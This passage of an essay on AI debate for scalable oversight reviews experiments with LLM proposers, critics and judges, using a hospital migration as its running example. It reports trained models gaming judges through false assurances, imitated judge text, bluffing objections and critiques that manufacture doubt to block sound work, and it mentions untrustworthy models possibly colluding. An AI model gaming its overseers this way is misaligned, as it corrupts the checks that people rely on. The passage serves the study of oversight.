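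A commenter on the post objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 just by approving and refusing in more even proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose on the original tasks, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. The gains on those tasks therefore don't come from the choice of measure.

### When the critic is worth hearing

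Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

One programming problem asked for a tree whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found nothing wrong and approved the program. When the critic argued that the smallest possible total was higher than the program assumed, the judge tried a tree with three points and a requested total of 3. It saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and refused to approve the program.

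The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. Its critic correctly identified that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge approved the program with 99 percent confidence, citing a special rule for 0 that the code did not contain.

To measure how common this behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and label whether the judge had done any checking of its own. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Judges in the three successful pairings did so in at least 78 percent of cases with or without a critic. Nobody compared the model's labels with a human's, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

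Checking may matter less than this suggests. In the follow-up post, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it catches, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the critic's skill and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". The original study had five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether a skilled critic would be enough by itself.

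A better judge needs the critic less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Their instructions also required the judge to have a specific input and a traced wrong output before calling a program wrong. If in doubt, the judge was to lean towards calling the program correct. These rules gave the proposer the presumption and held the critic to a demanding standard. The judge was also instructed to verify the program independently and to distrust the proposer's defence of it.

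Removing all these instructions for the original Qwen judge raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774, but the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847. Debate's advantage fell from 14.1 points to 7.3, so about half of the original gain came from instructions that had hurt the judge in consultancy. For gpt-oss, removing them lowered the scores in every format, partly because the judge produced more unreadable verdicts.

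This is the closest these experiments come to directly testing a burden of proof. The Qwen results suggest that such rules have little effect after a good critique. But the researchers removed several instructions at once, so the effect of the presumption alone is unknown.

### A critic that must object

In a 2026 study, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether a judge's verdicts can pick out good answers when the proposer has many attempts. The team did not allow the critic to concede. For each question, it generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in some runs, 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then favoured the answers that the judge rated highest. This method, called best-of-N, is a stand-in for training that takes less compute.

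Suppose a judge who hasn't read any critiques gives a polished but wrong program a 90 percent chance of being correct and a plain, correct program an 80 percent chance. Best-of-N selects the higher-rated program, which is the wrong one. If the judge lowers the ratings to 40 and 70 percent after reading critiques of both, best-of-N selects the correct program.

On programming problems, selecting the proposer's solutions with the judge alone made the proposer win more often while its accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A critic also helped with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Choosing the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating made no clear further difference. According to a follow-up comment on the study, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's ratings over many critiques, which smooths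 out accidental high scores.

Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. However, they reduced it on Lean proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, chosen because the proposer usually got them wrong, so these differences between tasks are tentative.

One exchange shows how a weak judge treats a specific objection. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. One critique reported that the formula matched in several small cases but called it wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. Another critique cited the case of three points in a row, starting from the middle one, and gave the true answer as 4 and the formula's answer as 6. The judge's rating fell to zero.

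The critic is right that the formula is wrong, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The critic met a burden of production by naming a case, and the judge ruled correctly but missed the critic's mistake. A judge like this would probably also believe an invented counterexample to a correct program.

A critic that must object also gives the judge less information, because it objects whether or not the answer is wrong, and only the content of the objection can help. When the critic may agree, its decision to object is also evidence. In Elasky and colleagues' figures, the Gemini critic was right about 97 percent of the time when it objected, and the smaller Qwen critic about 67 percent. If the hospital knew its critic's record, it could tell how seriously to take an objection that the judge didn't understand.

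### Answers that fail scrutiny

In prover-verifier deliberation, a proposal can fail without a rival answer replacing it. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the model that answers, which must support its answer with three to five checkable claims. A second model then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, and the first model must defend that claim or revise the answer. After 12 turns without a decision, the answer fails. The system reports only answers that the second model accepts and the first has never revised, and it can withhold the rest.

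Sedoc and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as its examiner, on 198 graduate-level science questions. The system accepted 77 percent of the answers without revision, and 84.2 percent of those were correct, compared with 52.2 percent of the rest. It therefore accepted roughly 24 of the 46 wrong answers and withheld roughly 24 of the 152 correct ones.

Requiring the examiner to issue at least one challenge before accepting any answer reduced the number of wrong answers accepted to about 13, but increased the number of correct answers withheld to about 42.

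The second model may not have been necessary. Asking Sonnet each question eight times, and reporting only unanimous answers, gave 91.5 percent accuracy on 72 percent of the questions. That was better than either examiner, though it took eight model calls per question instead of about three or six. But the methods catch different mistakes. The examiner stopped eight of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet repeated unanimously.

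The burden of proof was worse than useless when the examiner knew too little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the answers Haiku accepted were correct 15.2 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it could not assess. They also assume that the answering model is sincerely defending its best answer, so the results provide little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive its examiner.

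### Two sides with the same job

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a debate in which both sides had equal duties. They assigned two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to defend opposing statements about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words.

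The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a statement about how the US government regulated them. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The study had 507 human judges across five conditions, but the percentages for this debate come from only 92 of them, of whom 38 were correct at first and 53 at the end. The consultancy group had about 80 judges, and a larger share of them were correct at the start. The two groups ended nine percentage points apart, which could easily be due to chance in groups of that size. The improvement within the debate group is therefore better evidence than the comparison with consultancy.

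Most model judges did not improve with debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could not help them much, but that doesn't explain why some judges got worse.

Carro and colleagues imposed a lot of structure on debate, including a rule that each debater keep to one consistent line of argument. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines a looser form.

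### What the comparisons isolate

Only the digit game compared equal and unequal duties using the same debating programs and judge, and there the commitment rule also made the judge's question easier. No experiment with language models reports such a comparison. Elasky and colleagues found gains with a proposer and critic, while Carro and colleagues found few gains for model judges when debaters were assigned sides. But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and measures, so the contrast can't show that unequal duties work better.

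Elasky and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy shows what a critic adds, because in most runs the judge saw the same solution in both conditions. Comparing full debate with the critic's opening alone shows what rebuttals add. Neither comparison tests whether the critic should have to offer a solution of its own. Elasky and colleagues tried a debate between two proposers but abandoned it early because neither proposer had a reason to engage with the other's solution.

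Carro and colleagues' consultancy had no opponent, but it also differed from their debate in letting the judge question the consultant and in having the consultant defend the false statement half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments also found consultancy weaker than debate when the consultant was assigned the false side half the time. A judge who always believed such a consultant would be right 50 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for a judge who always believed the larger Qwen model defending its own programs. Much of the difference between studies of consultancy may come from whether the consultant is assigned a side or defends its own answer.

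A direct test would keep the solutions fixed and change one duty at a time. In one condition the critic could object without offering an alternative, and in another it would have to supply a better solution. A separate comparison would change only the instruction about what to do when in doubt.

### Judges who lean and judges who never hesitate

Judges tend to agree with the proposer when no one argues against it, whether or not its solution is correct. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions without any argument, it refused about 35 percent of the correct ones and approved about 41 percent of the wrong ones. After the proposer argued for them, it refused only 4 percent of the correct ones but approved 70 percent of the wrong ones.

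A judge may also favour whoever speaks last. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential speeches because of earlier evidence for this. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the two sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, but the judge always read the critic's second, so some of the critic's influence could come from the reading order. In Arcadia Alignment's Lean debates, the proposer won more often when a rebuttal gave it the last word, but its accuracy fell. The order might explain this, or the rebuttal itself might have been persuasive.

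Most of these experiments did not let the judge say it was undecided. Elasky and colleagues required a verdict of correct or incorrect, and Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer yes or no. Sedoc and colleagues let the examiner keep asking questions, but Haiku used an average of 1.7 of its 12 turns. When one model played both roles in a single response, it always accepted its own answer unless the instructions required a challenge first.

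A rule about ties has no effect if the judge is never undecided. The hospital could instruct its judge to refuse the move when in doubt, but a judge that reported 99 percent confidence in everything would never apply that instruction. Its own leaning would decide the unclear cases. If it tended to believe the agent in those cases, the burden of persuasion would in practice fall on the critic, even though the hospital's rule puts it on the agent.

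### Correcting for the order of speeches

Irving and colleagues proposed three remedies for unequal speaking order, and each needs some adjustment when one side proposes and the other objects.

When both sides give their speeches simultaneously, neither can tailor its speech to the other's latest one. Simultaneous speeches can begin only after the proposal, because the critic needs something to examine. The judge also still has to read one speech before the other.

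A points handicap corrects a bias that someone has measured. Suppose a judge sides with the second speaker in 60 percent of evenly matched debates, which is odds of 3 to 2. Dividing the second speaker's odds by 1.5 in every debate would turn a 60 percent verdict for the second speaker into an even one, and a 90 percent verdict into about 86 percent. The hospital would have to measure the bias again whenever it changed the judge.

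Presenting the arguments in both orders requires no such measurement. Carro and colleagues did this for each of their 100 debates. A proposer and critic can't swap roles, but the judge can read the same speeches twice, once with the critic's first and once with the agent's first. This also reveals doubt that the judge doesn't report. If the judge approves the hospital's move in one order and refuses it in the other, the hospital can treat the judge as undecided and apply the rule about ties.

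## How each side learns to exploit its role

The language models in those debates followed instructions, and nobody rewarded them for winning. In debate training, a model gets a reward whenever the judge sides with it, whether it solved the problem or fooled the judge. The proposer and the critic can learn different tricks because they need opposite verdicts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply another model's reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge that could not learn from its mistakes. The judge solved about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook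 it. The researchers knew the right answers but, except in one comparison run, used them only to measure accuracy.

### A proposer with no opponent

In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge read it without hearing from anyone else. The judge voted eight times independently, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. This is open consultancy with training added. The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy rose and then fell.

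One problem from late in training concerns a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile, one at a time and in numbered order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, and the proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. Including those cases gives 704. The proposer gave repeated assurances that its logic was clean, and the judge restated the argument and approved it.

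Such assurances became routine. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained text that imitated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations also got shorter during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Its numerator is the number of correct approvals times the number of correct refusals, minus the number of wrong approvals times the number of wrong refusals. Its denominator is the square root of the product of four totals: approvals, refusals, correct solutions and wrong solutions.

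Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 68 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient is (68 × 17 − 8 × 7) ÷ √(76 × 24 × 75 × 25), or 0.59. If a more persuasive proposer gets 74 correct and 22 wrong solutions approved, its reward rises from 0.76 to 0.96, but the coefficient falls to 0.24. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal judge hacking by either side. The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline.

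Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a hospital agent could learn to fool its judge on routine requests and use the same methods on tonight's move.

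### What the critic added

In the debate condition, a critic read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. The proposer's reward was its share *r* of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of eight votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A single model played both roles, with a different prompt for each. It could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique.

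With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. It was 77.3 percent when rewards were based on the true answers, which is roughly the best result that training on a judge's verdicts could achieve. The critic therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers.

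That percentage is fragile because Kenton and colleagues trained on true answers only once. The same improvement would be 57 percent of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37 percent if it had peaked one point higher. Their analysis gives debate a 99.87 percent chance of having the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is too high because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

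Keeping the judge accurate throughout training matters more than raising its peak accuracy, because nobody can find the peak without the true answers. Kenton and colleagues located it in each run by checking accuracy. A developer training a model to write research proposals would see only the reward. In the baseline, the reward was still rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so the developer would have no reason to stop at the peak. With a critic, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly.

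The win rate can stay steady while both sides improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues checked whether training had settled by matching each side against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40 percent of training and the critic for the first 25 percent, and neither made consistent progress afterwards.

The critic sometimes did what the designers wanted. One problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers, and the proposer's answer came to about 15.86. The critic explained in a few sentences that no three positive numbers could produce the value the answer relied on. The judge rightly ruled against the proposer, as the true minimum is about 15.97.

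When the judge saw a second solution instead of a critique and chose the better of the two, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. The judge compared the solutions without any debate about them, so this result doesn't test the 2018 game. It does suggest that a rival answer is not enough without the second model's objections.

### How the critic stopped agreeing

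Elasky and colleagues used an untrained critic that was free to agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic similar freedom in its default prompt. They told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer, and wrote that its "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

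The reward explains the change. Suppose a solution is correct. If the critic confirms it, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic earns nothing. If the critic instead quibbles about the wording of the problem and sways one vote, it earns 0.125. Kenton and colleagues saw many such quibbles. They seldom won a majority, but the critic was rewarded for each vote and lost nothing when an objection was false.

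Its more effective objections pointed to steps the proposer really had skipped. Even these could mislead, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a correct answer can rest on incomplete reasoning. To know whether the gap mattered, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues think this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only needs to check one small flaw.

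Training also overrode bad instructions to the proposer. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. In both roles, reward outweighed instructions, making the proposer more honest than it was told to be and the critic less so. A duty that appears only in a prompt is therefore unlikely to survive training if breaking it earns more reward. Kenton and colleagues describe instructing the proposer to deceive as a mild test and leave learned deception for later work.

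Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept a critic that argues this way. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible argument regardless of guilt, and they say a critic that lies does not mean the method has failed. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic.

A hospital that uses the critic to help decide on tonight's move would be relying on the part these researchers discard. However, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a developer could train models by debate and then sometimes run the full debate on real tasks to catch bad behaviour. They warn that already untrustworthy models might collude to fool the judge.

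### The length of a critique

In preliminary runs with no limit on critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. This is probably because a judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong solutions almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

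Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing them more the further they exceeded the limit. The proposer's solution had no word limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three settings, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, so the balance might not hold at much higher limits. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be the normal result of debate training with current models unless the players are restricted in some way.

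Policy debate has strict time limits, but debaters still spread (speak very fast to make more arguments than their opponents can answer) because an unanswered argument counts as true. The debates run by Kenton and colleagues had no such rule. A critic could fit twelve objections into 150 words, but each would get about twelve words, and the judge would still have to find one of them convincing.

The limit also keeps out good criticism. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that review code, notes that longer critiques usually score higher for catching a known bug and covering the serious ones. A critic can describe the hospital's missing room numbers in one sentence but might need a page to explain a fault that arises only when three programs run at once. Kenton and colleagues regard this loss of detail as a drawback of their method.

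### Better proposals from a misled judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. They found that the proposer's accuracy rose. With the weakest judge, it rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with true answers as the reward. However, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. When the critic spoke last, it learned to agree at first and attack after the proposer's final reply. These results come from a single training run for each condition, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

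A proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares different attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks leave correct solutions with 20 percent of the votes and wrong ones with 5 percent. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still score four times as high as wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment likewise says that the judge's signal only needs to be informative on average.

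But such a judge would be useless for approving actions. A hospital would soon stop using a judge that refused 80 percent of safe changes, even if it also refused 95 percent of unsafe ones. Rising proposer accuracy is therefore good evidence for debate as a training method but poor evidence that the trained critic should help approve actions.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems as the reason the judge stayed reliable in one experiment and deteriorated in the other. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and a 768-token cap on its reasoning artificially held it back. When the proposer is usually right, the critic has few real errors to find and must invent others.

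Any successful training could create the same situation. If a proposer's accuracy improves from 60 to 90 percent, its share of wrong answers falls from 40 to 10 percent, and the critic has to rely more on false objections to keep winning. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, accuracy levelled off at about 75 percent, which left the critic plenty of real errors to point out. The word limits may also explain part of the difference between the experiments.

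### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues report that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest otherwise. A prompted critic provided most of the benefit, and selecting its most damaging critiques added almost nothing.

Arcadia Alignment suggests that its proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. Its method selected from at most 20 attempts, while reinforcement learning can develop behaviour the original model would almost never produce. A proposer might need many training steps to learn which errors a fixed critic overlooks. But Kenton and colleagues describe their own runs with frozen critics as preliminary, so the disagreement is unresolved.

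Arcadia Alignment's programming problems show when a stronger critic is likely to help. On five of the ten problems, selecting critiques improved the proposer's accuracy, apparently because the selected critiques were better at finding an input that made a wrong program fail. On another problem, the critic couldn't find a failing input even with ten tries, and selection made accuracy worse. Pressure to win helps a critic find the truth only if the critic is capable of finding it. Otherwise, the pressure selects for objections that merely sound right.

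### A reply for the weaker judge

To test a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, such as accusing the proposer of mistakes it had not made, and the judge often believed them.

The judge stayed most reliable when it saw both a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With rebuttals, the proposer was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge without them. In preliminary runs, rebuttals did not help the standard judge.

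Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals did not improve the judge's score when the critic was untrained. Rebuttals may have helped here because a critic that has learned to bluff gives the proposer more to correct. The proposer also misused its rebuttals, with emphatic and accusatory language, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. A right to reply can therefore help even when neither side uses it well, although nobody tested a duty to answer every point.

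### Training a prover and an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities instead of objections, and in theory a dishonest proposer can't gain by hiding a flaw. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play it. The models debated whether a given answer to a question about a long reading passage was correct, and more capable models decided whether the last subclaim was true.

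After each round of debates, the critic, here called the estimator, received a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Its accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no upward trend. The proposer received little or no reward, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, its subclaims had almost no connection with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave them probabilities near 50 percent.

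Hedging makes sense for an estimator that can't tell true subclaims from false ones. A probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the subclaim is true or false. A probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false. At that level of confidence, an estimator that is right 60 percent of the time would get an average penalty of 0.33. It would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time for its average penalty to be lower than 0.25.

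Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not match what reinforcement learning can teach, and they consider the problem structural. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that these models did not learn the game. They mention in the abstract strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the proposer hardly changed, so it can't have learned many. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory. They list small models and short debates among their limitations, and they did not test deliberately hidden flaws. It is still unknown whether a capable proposer would learn to hide flaws from a capable estimator.

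### Doubt and bulk

Suppose the hospital's judge must be 95 percent sure before approving a change. The judge reads the agent's plan for a sound migration and is 97 percent sure. A general warning about untested cases might reduce that to 94 percent, and the same warning would work against almost any proposal. A critic that is rewarded when the judge refuses therefore has an incentive to learn this warning instead of looking for faults in the plan.

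Now suppose the judge approves the move unless the critic identifies a fault and proves it. The critic has time to check 50 steps of the program. If the agent writes 100 steps and one is faulty, the critic has an even chance of checking the faulty one. If the agent spreads the same job over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 5 percent. An agent rewarded for approvals can therefore get more reward by writing longer programs, even if every line is readable.

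The experiments give much better evidence for the first danger, that critics learn to manufacture doubt. Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues both saw this happen. Neither team required the critic to prove a fault in order to win, so neither tested whether a proposer would respond to that requirement by producing a large volume of plausible material. The obfuscated arguments of 2019 and 2020 came from human debaters and from theory. Kenton and colleagues' unopposed proposer did learn to fool its judge, but mostly with shortcuts and false authority.

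A reward that depended only on the proposer losing pushed these critics towards doubt, and a heavy burden of proof alone can't explain their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the answer was correct and had no rule about what to do when unsure. Its instructions warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The instructions did place one burden of production on the proposer, which lost if it cited an advanced theorem without proving it.

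Kenton and colleagues tested one way to limit the bulk of a proposer's argument. In an experiment without a critic, they told the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a length limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format used up effort the model needed for the mathematics. The steps might be more useful with a critic to check them, but that combination has not been tried.

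### Paying the critic for being right

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic. With draws allowed, a critic that finds no error could accept a draw instead of inventing a fault. But if a draw gives each side half the reward, a critic that has found a real error and expects only 40 percent of the votes will also accept one, and the proposer then gets half the reward for a wrong answer.

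A more direct remedy is to check the objection. *RLAC* (2025) describes a training game for open-ended writing tasks in which a critic names one property that the answer probably lacks, such as a fact it should contain. A separate validator checks for that property, and the result trains both the critic and the model that wrote the answer. The critic therefore has a burden of production, and a vague complaint earns it no reward. The hospital could check the objection about its missing appointments by running the program on a record with no room number.

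The designers could add a penalty for each objection that the checker rejects. Suppose an upheld objection scores 1, agreement scores 0, and a rejected objection scores −*k*. If the checker never makes mistakes, a critic should object only when it estimates that the chance of a real fault is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). The penalty works like a standard of proof that the critic applies to its own objections. The calculation changes if the checker is right only 80 percent of the time, as the last column of the table shows.

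| Penalty for a rejected objection | How sure the critic must be, perfect checker | How sure the critic must be, checker right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 75% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | Never worth objecting |

With a penalty of 4 and the weaker checker, even a critic that is certain of a fault gains nothing on average by reporting it, because it would earn 1 four times in five and lose 4 the fifth time. A hospital that punished false alarms heavily could therefore silence an honest critic, and the agent would learn that its proposals go unchallenged. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious objection, but they have not tested this.

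Rewards can also create a small presumption in favour of the existing answer. *ReCrit* (2026) scores a round of criticism by what happens to the answer: 1 for turning a wrong answer right, −1 for turning a right answer wrong, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, and −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong. If a critique always reversed whether the answer was right, pressing it would raise the expected reward only when the answer had more than a 59 percent chance of being wrong. With a reward for final correctness alone, the threshold would be 50 percent.

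Such details affect what a critic learns even when it is not the proposer's opponent. In preliminary experiments with a small Qwen model, *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic based on another model's revised answers could make its suggestions more aggressive. These suggestions helped the other model correct wrong answers but also made it more likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

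Kenton and colleagues tested the most obvious way to reward justified agreement, which is to reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the true verdict. The critic then gains by defending a correct solution as well as by attacking a wrong one. They froze the proposer and used the known answers to set the reward, but the critic improved only slowly. In a separate run that rewarded it only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could evidently recognise many of the errors but struggled to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

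All these rewards need known answers or a reliable check, and debate is meant for tasks that have neither. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instead uses a judge that rewards a critique for identifying a real weakness that the other model then fixes. Such a critique is more useful than a refusal, but the critic can still gain by convincing the judge that an imaginary weakness is real.

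Training the judge might reduce that risk. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes training a judge model, then training debaters with equal roles to argue before it about stories it could not read. Anthropic (2023) described a judge that learns alongside the debaters, using questions with known answers. The hospital could build such questions from past changes to its systems, since it knows which of them lost records. A judge trained on those cases would have seen bluffing critics and evasive proposers before, though both sides might still learn new tricks on proposals whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

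## Setting the default and the standard of proof for an action

A judge trained on the hospital's past changes still has to rule on tonight's change, and Irving and colleagues did not design debate for such rulings. They use one debate per action, and only in training, where an occasional wrong verdict does little harm.

When a debate decides whether an action in a live system goes ahead, every wrong verdict has consequences, and small error rates add up. Suppose the migration has 400 steps, the hospital holds a debate about each one, and the judge wrongly refuses 1 percent of sound steps, independently. Even if every step were sound, the migration would have only about a 2 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finishing. Otherwise it would stop partway, with some records in each database. The hospital would do better to debate the whole plan once, and to debate again only at points where stopping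 is safe.

### How sure the judge must be

Call the move sound if carrying it out would turn out better than refusing it, and let *p* be the judge's probability that it is sound. Let *H* be the cost of a wrong approval and *B* the cost of a wrong refusal, each compared with making the right decision. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, and refusing has an expected cost of *pB*. The judge should approve only if approving costs less, which means:

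*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If a bad migration would do the hospital 19 times as much harm as another week with a slow database, the judge must be more than 95 percent sure that the migration is sound. That means the odds that it is sound must exceed *H*/*B*, which here is 19 to 1. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, anything above 50 percent would be enough. To set the ratio, the hospital only has to say how many needless delays it would accept to prevent one bad migration, without putting a price on a missed appointment.

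A judge who can say only "somewhere between 90 and 98 percent" still needs a burden of persuasion to know which way to rule.

*H* is an average over the faults the debate has not ruled out. The critic can therefore change the verdict by showing that the suspected fault would erase every appointment instead of a few old ones, even if the fault is no more likely than before. The agent can raise *B* by showing that the old database may fail this week.

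### Counting the danger once

A hospital that fears a bad migration might require a high probability that the migration is sound before approving it. It might also tell the judge to start from a low probability that the agent's proposals are sound. Both can be right, because the threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, while the starting probability depends on how often this agent's proposals are sound.

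Suppose nine in ten of the agent's past proposals were sound, so the odds start at 9 to 1. To reach 19 to 1, the debate has to produce evidence about 2.1 times as likely if the move is sound as if it isn't. Now suppose the hospital also tells the judge to start from even odds, because mistakes do so much harm. The evidence must then be 19 times as likely if the move is sound. A proposal that only just passes has true odds of 9 × 19, or 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4 percent. That standard would make sense if a bad migration did 171 times as much harm as a delay, but the hospital had put the figure at 19.

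The judge has good reason to start with a lower probability if the agent is new, has a poor record or may be trying to deceive the hospital. One fact can also rightly affect both numbers, since a sweeping change can go wrong in more ways and does more damage when it does. But it is a mistake to lower the probability just because the damage would be great. That confuses a presumption with a probability, a confusion Whately warned against.

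### What a burden on the proposer costs

These numbers are invented for illustration, because no experiment has isolated how a burden of proof affects a judge's error rates. An agent makes 1,000 proposals, 900 sound and 100 harmful. With equal burdens, the judge approves 95 percent of the sound proposals and 30 percent of the harmful ones. Putting the burden on the proposer lowers those rates to 80 percent and 5 percent.

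The burden cuts wrong approvals from 30 to 5 but raises wrong refusals from 45 to 180. It prevents 25 more bad actions and blocks 135 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 135/25, or 5.4, times *B*. The table also includes two rules that need no judge.

| Rule | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Cheapest when *H*/*B* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | Below 0.64 |
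| Equal burdens | 30 | 45 | 0.64 to 5.4 |
| Burden on the proposer | 5 | 180 | 5.4 to 144 |
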